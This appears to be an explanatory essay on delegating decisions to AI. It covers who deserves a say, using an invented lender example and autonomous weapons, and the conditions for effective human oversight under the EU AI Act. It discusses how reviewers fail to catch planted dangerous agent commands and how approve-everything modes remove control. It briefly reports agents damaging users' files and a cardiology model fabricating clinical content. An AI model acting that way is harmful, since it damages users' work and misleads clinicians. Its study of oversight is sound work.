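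Arrhenius also suggests a test for influence. A person has some influence over a choice between A and B if there is at least one possible combination of everyone's preferences in which A wins if and only if that person prefers A. An applicant who may write to the lender's directors passes only if the letter would tip the decision in some situation. Fung and Gray use the word more loosely, so a "say" can be much weaker than a vote. They count a vote, a turn to speak at a hearing, representation by a union and even a legal duty on the decision-maker to review effects on others.

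### Whelan's boundary problem

Suppose the lender agrees to let the affected people vote on whether it may score applicants. Someone asks whether people in the next town, where the lender plans to open a branch, should vote too. The lender could put that question to a vote, but it would first have to decide who may vote on it, and every further vote would raise the same question.

In 1983, the political theorist Frederick Whelan named the problem of deciding who gets a say "the boundary problem". A group cannot vote on who its members are unless it already has members to cast the votes. Whelan concluded that democracy, as a method for making group decisions, cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group".

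The problem also arises in practice. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives the example of a referendum on congestion charges in Stockholm in which only city residents could vote, although many suburban commuters would have to pay. In Northern Ireland, a unionist and a nationalist who are equally committed to democracy may both want a referendum on the region's future but disagree about whether to hold it in Northern Ireland alone, across the United Kingdom or across the island of Ireland.

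The all-affected principle picks out the members without a vote, which may seem to solve the problem. Whelan objected that it would require a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius answers by distinguishing an ideal from a decision method. Utilitarians think the best act is the one that produces the most well-being, but instead of trying to calculate this every time they act, they follow rules of thumb and use the ideal to judge those rules. In the same way, the all-affected principle can be a standard for judging electorates even if nobody could use it to assemble one from scratch.

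This reply ends the regress in theory, since a principle determines the right electorate, not an earlier vote. But somebody still has to apply the principle, and people who disagree about whom a decision affects will also disagree about who should draw up the list of those affected. In the lender's case, the lender will probably draw up the list unless a regulator steps in.

### Goodin's argument that nearly everyone counts

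Even someone honestly trying to list everyone affected by a decision would have trouble deciding where to stop. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle that everyone affected should have a say, taken seriously, includes nearly everyone in the world.

He starts from the fact that the outcome of a decision determines who is affected by it. If the lender considers scoring and rejects it, nothing changes for applicants. So if the principle covers only people the actual decision affects, applicants are entitled to vote on scoring only if the vote goes in favour of it. Nobody could then know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over.

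To avoid this, the principle has to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But choosing the options is also a decision that affects people. A lender that considers only whether to use a score has already decided not to lend to small farmers in Kenya, who might have gained a great deal if that had been an option. If every option that could have been on the agenda counts, the principle includes almost everyone. Goodin accepts this conclusion and would give everyone a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

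*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the principle, treats Goodin's version as the only coherent one, but adds that this version can't draw boundaries, which is what people wanted the principle for. Goodin sees less of a loss. In his paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Bowman (2022), he argues that national electorates made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours, because living nearby was a good proxy for frequent and deep interaction. He says it has become a worse proxy as more of people's actions affect others far away.

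A less drastic response keeps the step about options but counts only options the decision-maker could realistically choose, and only effects on important interests. This makes the group smaller, but its boundary is vague. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, applies a version of the all-affected principle to AI systems and acknowledges that it is hard to tell exactly who is affected and how much, and that the answer can change quickly. For example, adding one input to the lender's score can change overnight which applicants fail.

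### The all-subjected principle

In 1989 Dahl stated the narrower all-subjected principle, under which the deciding group should include all adults "subject to the binding collective decisions of the association". It gives no say to people whom a decision affects but does not bind.

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains why being bound by a government's decisions might matter more than being affected by them. Governments require people to obey a large body of laws and back those laws with threats. This shapes a person's whole life and carries a risk of domination, and a vote gives some protection against that risk. Someone who loses money because a neighbouring country changes its tariffs has an interest at stake but does not have to obey that country's laws.

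It is less clear that the principle keeps the group small. Goodin points out that states criminalise terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they happen, so almost everyone is formally subject to the laws of many foreign states. Miller replies that being subject to a law supports a claim to inclusion only if the law shapes one's life, and a law one will never encounter does not. But he admits that the principle can also exclude too many people. A residents' association that decides to plant trees and repaint buildings binds nobody, yet every resident should surely be able to take part. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties and may work better as one part of the all-affected principle than as a rival to it.

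A private lender has no power to command, which makes it an awkward case for the all-subjected principle. A refused applicant must still obey the same rules as before, so the principle, read strictly, gives nobody on the lender's list a say. A welfare office that scored its claimants would be different, since it can demand information and order repayments. Miller's reason for the principle suggests a looser reading, in which people are subject to a system if it opens and closes important options for them and they have no practical way to avoid it. If every bank buys the same score, a refusal has much the same effect as a legal bar on borrowing.

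The table applies both principles to the lender's scoring system.

| Group | What the system changes for them | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Whether they get a loan, and on what terms | Included | Not on the strict reading; included on the looser one if other lenders use the same score |
| Their families | Where they live and what they can afford | Included | Excluded |
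| Competitors: rival borrowers and rival lenders | Who gets a limited sum of money; which customers go elsewhere | Included, often with small stakes | Rival borrowers count as applicants; rival lenders do not count |
| Future applicants | Rules that will be in place before they apply | Included if possible effects count | Excluded until they apply |
| People abroad | Money that a relative would have sent; scores from a foreign bank that buys the same model | Included on Goodin's version; on narrower ones, only if an important interest is at stake | Excluded, except as customers of the foreign bank |

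The second row shows that the all-subjected principle can miss people whom a decision affects. If an applicant is refused, their children may lose their home, but the children are not subject to the system on either reading.

Some people may also have a claim to a say that neither principle explains. Fung and Gray describe the view of the philosopher Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain as a non-citizen and had no vote in the Brexit referendum. She thinks she was owed some influence because she contributed to the country's cooperative arrangements, not because the result affected her. By similar reasoning, past borrowers whose repayment records went into the lender's model might have a claim even if they never apply for another loan.

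### Nozick's objection

Some philosophers deny that affected people are owed a say at all. The best-known objection is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), where four men propose marriage to one woman. Her decision will greatly affect all four, as well as any other women who hope to marry one of them. Nobody would suggest that she and the men vote on whom she marries. She has the right to decide, so the men have no right to a say, however much they care about the result.

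In another of Nozick's examples, someone lends a bus to a group of people for a year, and they organise their lives around it. When the owner asks for it back, they reply that they should have a say because the decision affects them. Nozick thinks this claim plainly has no merit.

He then argues more generally that some things that affect people, such as killing them or cutting off an arm, violate their rights and are wrong whether or not anyone votes, while others are decisions that somebody else has a right to make. He doubts that any significant decisions fall outside these two groups. The lender's directors are deciding what to do with the lender's own money, so applicants who want a say resemble the suitors or the people on the bus.

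One reply is that this argument assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Before women could vote, parliaments had the legal right to make laws that deeply affected them, but that didn't show that women had no claim to a say. Nozick could answer that those parliaments had a legal right but no moral one. His argument would then depend on his theory of moral rights, in which property rights are very strong. Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks such rights are especially hard to defend for AI systems, because the systems often contain open-source code and technology developed with public subsidy, and developers sometimes use unjustly acquired data to build them. That seems a good reply about the scoring model, but it has less force for the money the lender lends.

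A widely sold scoring system can also leave people with fewer alternatives than one woman's refusal does. A suitor she turns down can court someone else, but an applicant whom the score underrates may get the same refusal at every bank. The marriage example would be much less persuasive if one piece of software chose husbands for every woman in the country.

Miller, who is no libertarian, concedes part of the objection but still holds that affected people are owed something. A selection committee should consider each candidate's interests impartially but should not invite the candidates to join the committee. The employees of firms that bid for a government contract have a lot at stake but should play no part in awarding it. Affected people can generally demand due consideration of their interests, sometimes consultation, and in fewer cases still a place in the deciding group. Nozick allows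 that the person with the right to decide may have to take the effects on others into account, so he and Miller disagree less than it first appears.

Miller's examples concern single outcomes, where participants would be judges in their own case. They don't show that job candidates should have no say over the rules, such as whether software may score their facial expressions. Past and future candidates would have conflicting interests in any particular job, but they could have good reasons to agree on how employers should choose.

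### Power in proportion to stakes

The principles discussed so far sort people into those who get a say and those who do not. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose a sliding scale: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is the difference the available options make to their interests, meaning how well their life goes and not only their finances. Feeling strongly about a decision isn't enough to give someone a stake. Under this principle, people with no stake get no formal power, and equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election.

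Suppose ten people will vote on whether the lender may use postcodes in its score. Six live in prosperous districts and four in poor ones. Using postcodes would give the six cheaper loans, raising each of them from 81 to 100 on a scale of how well a person's life is going. It would lower each of the four from 16 to 1. With equal votes, the proposal passes by six to four.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would instead weight each vote. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x. The weight of that person's vote between x and y is

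|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where f is a function that can give priority to people who are badly off, by making each extra point count for less as a person's position improves. Take f to be the square root. Each of the six then has a weight of 10 − 9 = 1, and each of the four has a weight of 4 − 1 = 3. Postcodes lose by twelve to six.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes according to their interests, this method always selects the option with the higher total of f(I). The winning side has the larger sum of weights, and each weight is the size of one person's gain or loss, so the gains from the winning option exceed the losses. A majority with little at stake therefore cannot impose a great loss on a minority.

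But the result depends on f. Without the square root, each of the six has a weight of 19 and each of the four a weight of 15, so postcodes win by 114 to 60. Only the priority given to the badly off has changed. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that stakes have to come from a theory of justice. So even before a vote is held, people who disagree about justice will disagree about how many votes each person should have.

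Stakes are also hard to measure in practice. A person's stake changes with the options. An applicant may care a great deal about whether the lender uses a score at all and very little about which of two similar scores it buys, so each pair of options needs its own weights. Applicants asked to report their own stakes would have a reason to exaggerate. If the lender measured the stakes itself, it might already know which option was better, and the vote would be unnecessary. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that one can often know how much people have at stake without knowing which option they would prefer. That is plausible for a new road through a village, but less so for the postcode example, where anyone who could calculate the four residents' losses would know how they would vote.

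Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rival rule from Goodin and Tanasoca that avoids measuring people's stakes. Everyone receives the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like, which would reveal how much each decision matters to them. The rule works badly for hidden systems, though, because people won't reserve votes for decisions about a score they don't know exists.

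Proportionality also offers a reply to Nozick. The woman has far more at stake in her marriage than any suitor, so she should have far more power over it. But if her stake is 50 and an eager suitor has sixty relatives with a stake of 1 each, the relatives outvote her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can prevent this by counting her interest in running her own life as a very large part of her stake. But they would then seem to be choosing the number to match a right to decide that she already has. They describe their principle as a guideline and not an exact formula. The principle is more useful for rules that many people share than for decisions that belong to one person.

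### The target of an autonomous weapon

Suppose a commander releases a weapon that selects and fires on people within a set area. The person it fires on is more affected than anyone else, but nobody consults them, and they have no choice about whether a machine makes the decision.

So the attack fails the every-person test, even if an attentive officer checks the machine's proposed target and approves the shot. The every-person reading would therefore forbid the attack whoever controls the weapon, and by the same reasoning it would forbid a soldier from attacking with a rifle and no machine. Pacifists may welcome this conclusion, but it removes the distinction that campaigners for meaningful human control wanted to draw between attacks that a human really judges and those that no human does.

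Humanitarian law forbids attacks on people who are clearly surrendering, so a defender of the reading might say that soldiers have a kind of choice. They have it only if they know that a weapon is nearby and the weapon can recognise surrender. A civilian whom the weapon mistakes for a soldier doesn't have this choice, because they aren't fighting and so can't choose to stop.

Proportionality gives a different result if the target is about to shoot five people, because their combined stakes exceed the target's and they could vote for the attack to go ahead. But nobody could hold such a vote, and the commander, who may be in no danger, would have almost no weight in it. Miller's idea of due consideration is closer to the law of war, which requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians but not to give them a say. Nozick would add that killing an innocent person violates a right that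 no vote could remove. A very large stake can therefore support a strict limit on what anyone may do, as well as a share in the decision.

### A procedure for listing and sorting affected people

Someone who has to judge a particular delegation can put these ideas to work in six steps.

1. State the decision and the alternatives. Specify whether it concerns the choice to delegate, the objective, the rules or a single outcome. For the lender, one alternative to scoring is a credit officer who reads every file.

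2. List the people whom any realistic alternative would affect. Start with those the system scores, then add those who depend on them, those who want the same thing, those who will meet the system later, and those elsewhere who feel its effects. Record where the list stops and why.

3. Grade each group's stake by the worst likely result for a member, since an average can hide a few ruined lives. A stake is high if someone could lose their life, liberty, health, home or livelihood. It is low if they could recover quickly and cheaply.

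4. Check whether each group can avoid the system. Its members must know that the system exists, have an alternative that does not rely on it, and be able to afford the switch. If leaving would cost them the very thing at stake, they cannot avoid it.

5. Match each group to a claim, using the table below. Keep people off any panel that rules on their own case. If nobody can ask the people with the most at stake, as with the weapon's target, consider a limit on the delegation itself.

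6. Let people challenge the list, and revise it whenever the deployer changes the system's inputs, its cut-off or the place where it operates.

| | Can avoid the system | Cannot avoid the system |
|---|---|---|
| High stake | Consultation, and help to keep the alternative open | A choice of their own, or a share in decisions about delegation and rules |
| Low stake | Due consideration | Due consideration, with consultation if the group is large |

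The fourth step matters because people with the most at stake are often the least able to leave. A family that needs a mortgage this month cannot bargain with a lender that has hundreds of other customers. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the power to leave can replace a say only in large, anonymous groups where people's interests are simple enough that leaving shows what was wrong. When an applicant goes to another bank, the first bank does not learn from this that its score is inaccurate for people with irregular incomes.

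People seeking a loan for a first home belong in the top right of the table if most lenders use the same score. So do their children, though a parent or another trustee would have to speak for them. Future applicants may belong there too, and a consumer body could represent them, since nobody knows who they are. A rival lender with a healthy business belongs in the bottom left. Borrowers abroad whose own bank buys the model may have high stakes and no alternative, but the duty to give them a say falls mainly on that bank.

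The grades are rough, and a deployer has an interest in keeping them low. A lender that decides who counts as affected also decides who may object, so a regulator or another outside body should hear challenges to the list.

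## Testing whether the responsible human can change the decision

The some-human reading requires less than the other two, since only one person has to control each decision. But an organisation can name someone as responsible without giving them any control. The lender's credit officer has a job title and a button that reverses refusals, so anyone judging the arrangement has to check whether wrong refusals are actually reversed.

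### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant change to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where everyone ignores what the overseer does. The credit officer has only a pseudo-option if an overnight update restores every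 score the officer changed.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. Overseers need to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they could intervene and what would happen if they did. A credit officer who sees only a score and a red label knows too little about the applicant to spot a mistake, even if they understand statistics well.

Overseers have self-control when they can decide on any course of action open to them and then carry it out. They can lose it through exhaustion, alcohol or the job itself. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of automated vehicles, a job in which so little happens that no normal person could stay attentive. Replacing that person with a more diligent one would not help much.

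Overseers have fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give other people's interests suitable weight. A racist who supervised university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use that control to mark down applicants of colour. Ordinary incentives can also distort an overseer's intentions. A manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates may resist correcting an unfair ranking if the correction means inviting people who look weaker on paper. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let doubtful cases through.

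Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible one with the right intentions. This standard is stricter than the tracing condition, which a well-informed manager who accepts responsibility could meet even if the button were broken. They add that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much a given context needs.

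### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes much of this a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring people and scoring their creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must supply them in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table matches these five things to the four conditions, largely as Sterz and colleagues do, and adds signs of failure that an outsider could look for.

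| Condition | How a failure shows | Nearest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Overrides have no effect, or somebody routinely cancels them | Overseers can disregard or reverse an output (14(4)(d)) and stop the system (14(4)(e)) |
| Epistemic access | Overseers cannot explain why they accepted a case, and they pass obvious errors | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits (14(4)(a)) and interpret its output (14(4)(c)) |
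| Self-control | Overseers catch fewer errors late in a shift or after a long run of routine cases | Partly 14(4)(d) and (e), and awareness of automation bias (14(4)(b)) |
| Fitting intentions | Overrides follow the overseer's prejudices or bonus, or stop when each one needs a report | Almost none, since the law concerns conduct more than motives |

Sterz and colleagues find it odd that Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, but not other psychological problems such as exhaustion. They also note that the article's list covers understanding the system's output but not its input. A credit officer who doesn't know that an applicant's recorded income is three years old may interpret the score correctly and still approve a wrong refusal.

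Article 14 mostly concerns what a system allows an overseer to do. A provider could comply by supplying a clear manual and a working override, even if the lender then gave its officer too many files to review properly. Article 26(2) partly closes this gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither provision sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

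Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception may matter as much as the rule, because a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

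"Separately" matters because a second verifier who simply agrees with the first stops no additional false matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each verifier rejects 30% of false matches. If their judgements are independent, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% get through, compared with 70% if the second simply agrees with the first. But independent verifiers also block more true matches. If each wrongly rejects 5% of them, the pair will block nearly 10%.

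None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market get a grace period, which ends in August 2030 for those intended for public authorities, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank.

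### Seconds per case and errors per thousand

Two calculations help to show whether an overseer could be effective. All the numbers in them are invented.

The first concerns time. Suppose the credit officer must review 400 refusals in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each case, or 63 if the officer takes an hour of breaks. This may be long enough to notice a mistyped date of birth but not to read a year of bank statements. If the officer spends ten minutes on each of 20 difficult files, the other 380 get about 44 seconds each, even without breaks.

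If a proper review takes six minutes, one officer can do 80 a day. The lender then has to hire four more officers or have the one officer review only a fifth of the refusals. Sterz and colleagues note that preselecting outputs for review can help overseers. But if the lender selects the refusals closest to the cut-off, where the system's predictions are least certain, the officer will miss an applicant whose very low score was caused by somebody else's unpaid debt.

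The second calculation concerns accuracy. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the errors, so 70 remain. The reviewer also wrongly reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 new errors. The total is 115 errors, 15 more than without the reviewer.

In general, let N be the number of decisions and E the number of errors among them. Let c be the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and w the share of sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The number of errors after review is:

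E(1 − c) + (N − E)w

If a reviewer corrects a share c of the E errors in N decisions and wrongly reverses a share w of the sound decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if cE is greater than (N − E)w. With 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, c must be more than nine times w, so a reviewer who wrongly reverses 5% of sound decisions would have to correct more than 45% of the errors.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. If the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewer adds 49 new ones by wrongly reversing 5% of the other 980. The lender would be worse off even if the reviewer caught all 20 original errors. A reviewer who was useful when the lender bought the system may therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if the reviewer is as accurate as before.

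Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they may not be. If the reviewer sees only refusals, each correction gives a loan to someone who deserved one, and each wrong reversal gives a loan to someone likely to default. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a bad loan would count the 30 corrections as 60, which is more than the 45 new errors, and would conclude that the reviewer is worth having.

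How well reviewers correct errors can matter as much as how well the software finds them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main US food-aid programme, where AI flags likely errors and staff correct them. When staff relied on the flags alone, raising the share of correctly flagged errors that they fixed from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that reached the target from 17 to 21. Raising the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged from 60% to 100% had the same effect. More jurisdictions reached the target when staff also did ordinary reviews, because these could find errors that the AI had missed.

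### Professionals who oversaw a discriminatory system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The centre recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

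One group of 460 participants decided without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, these overseers had complete causal power and knew about the main risk.

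The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic system than the fair one. They somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair system, and discriminated against women with the generic system. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants often ignored the system's advice, even when it graded one applicant well above the other, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends. Yet the recommendations still shifted choices overall towards men and Germans. An overseer who often overrules a system can therefore still pass on its discrimination, depending on which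 recommendations they overrule.

Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest a problem with their intentions. They saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The generic systems were about 91% accurate and the fair ones about 85%, so a participant who cared only about performance had some reason to follow the generic ones. The experiment used small payments and artificial tasks, and professionals may be more careful when real careers are at stake. But in a real bank they would also have a manager and a target to meet, which could make it harder to put fairness first.

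### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and changing files, have produced a great deal of data on human review. Many ask the user for permission before each risky step, which makes the user the overseer.

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether people read them. To find out, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

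The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that people do badly. Still, the self-control condition would lead one to expect the decline over a session, because a reviewer who sees only safe requests learns that there is no point in reading them.

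Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had given up the power to intervene by switching on a mode that approves everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user could still intervene but lacked epistemic access, because the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside the script.

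People sometimes approve without reading for reasons other than trust in the machine. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked more or less carefully depending on the stakes, the time they had and their interest in the task. Some chose to check less, while others did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approvals sometimes reflected fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that inferred what users want from those approvals could get it wrong.

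*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) blames the design of the agents, which requires users to pursue their own goal while assessing the agent's accuracy, judging the safety of its steps and foreseeing the consequences. This is a version of the role conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe, because time spent checking delays the work the person is using the agent to do. Even when they set out to check, participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors when reading a long record of an agent's steps.

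Like programmers, reviewers of loans or welfare claims see long runs of cases in which the machine is right, though the jobs differ in many ways and reviewers may take a person's livelihood more seriously than programmers take a file. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) mentions contractors who, according to a news report, lost their jobs grading OpenAI's answers because they had used AI to do the grading.

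### Automation bias in medicine

Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine, because researchers can show doctors cases with a known answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

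| Experience of the radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. This is evidence that expertise is worth paying for when choosing an overseer, but that it doesn't guarantee epistemic access. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the numbers don't predict what happens with any real product.

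*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect support reduced accuracy to well below the professionals' unaided level. The same review reports that explanations of the AI's output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. A deployer should not assume that adding explanations to the overseer's screen will help the overseer catch more errors.

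### Whether a nominal overseer is worse than none

In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight from around the world. According to Sterz and colleagues, many restricted decisions made solely by machines or stressed the need for human discretion. Green objected that these policies assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, even though there was no empirical evidence that they could. Human oversight might then do harm by making a flawed system look legitimate. An agency could adopt software that it would otherwise have had to reject, and respond to complaints by pointing to the overseer.

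Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the objection to companies and researchers. They compare the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which firms exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. People are reassured by the phrase without learning what the human can see, when the human can intervene or whether an intervention has any effect. The phrase can also have legal consequences, since some rights apply only when no human takes part in a decision, and a powerless overseer may take the blame when something goes wrong.

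A 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating something. It reduced performance when the AI was better than the humans and improved it otherwise. This is consistent with a reviewer having fewer errors to correct and more sound decisions to wrongly overturn as the system improves.

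However, that benchmark is demanding, because a human and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the people who would otherwise have made the decisions. The invented lender makes 115 errors with the reviewer and 100 with the system alone. If credit officers without any software would make 150, applicants are better off with the reviewed system than before. If the officers would make 80, and the lender bought the system only because a human reviewer made it seem safe, the reviewer's presence has led to 35 additional errors, rather than the 15 found by comparing with the system alone. Testing Green's objection requires all three error counts, and deployers rarely publish any of them.

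Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from bad design. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that poor arrangements create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They argue for at least three layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, as when a radiologist fixes a report. Others watch results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. They can catch patterns that no reviewer of single cases could see, such as a refusal rate that has doubled in one district. Compliance staff enforce the law and the organisation's contracts.

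Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the human or the AI alone. The meta-analysis counts against the third goal but has less bearing on the first. A credit officer who stops the system after it starts refusing every applicant born in February is useful even if the officer doesn't improve its decisions when it is working normally.

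There is some experimental evidence that better design can improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns debt lawsuits in which the defendant never responds, so a reviewer must check whether the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. An AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25%, and reduced their errors about the balance of the debt by 62%. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised study of heart patients' cases in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually spotted these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall.

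Both groups were checking things that a trained person could verify, such as a date in a document or a feature of a scan. A credit score is a prediction, and an officer has no document that shows whether an applicant would have repaid. The results support the reply more for checkable facts than for predictions. The data on AI agents point in a similar direction. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run single commands. People may have more to disagree with in a plan, but they also seem to engage more when someone asks for their judgement than when they only have to click to approve.

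*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) draws a similar lesson from the Joint Research Centre's own experiment. It recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system that monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. Green likewise wanted evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. The two sides therefore disagree less about what deployers should do than about how often deployers will succeed. A deployer can't answer Green's objection without measuring its overseers, and a demonstrated fall in errors would be a good answer.

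### A checklist for the overseer's control

Time, information and authority are fairly easy to inspect. The override rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. In the invented example, the reviewer overrides 75 of 1,000 decisions, and only 30 of those overrides (40%) are correct. A colleague who overrides 20 decisions, 18 of them correctly, would leave 84 errors instead of 115. For yes-or-no decisions, each correct override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so review reduces the total only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

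To measure accuracy, a second reviewer can judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include accepted outputs as well as overrides, because any system errors the first reviewer missed are among the accepted outputs. A lender can't measure accuracy from repayment records alone, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

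An auditor can also plant errors, as Anthropic did, provided no real applicant suffers from them. Estimating the catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If the overseer catches 6 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If they catch 60 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 24% to 37%.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into detailed questions for employers. Some are useful for any deployer, such as whether more than one person oversees each case, whether overseers can adjust outputs outside a list of predefined exceptions, and whether their disagreements lead to changes in the system.

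| Item | What to ask the deployer for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Hours spent on review, divided by the number of cases, and the range across cases | The average is shorter than the time it takes to read a file |
| Information | The screen the overseer sees, and the overseer's own explanation of ten recent cases | The overseer can repeat the score but not say what might make it wrong |
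| Authority to overrule | The written rule on overrides, and what happened after the last fifty | Overriding needs a manager's consent or extra paperwork and accepting does not, or the original output comes back |
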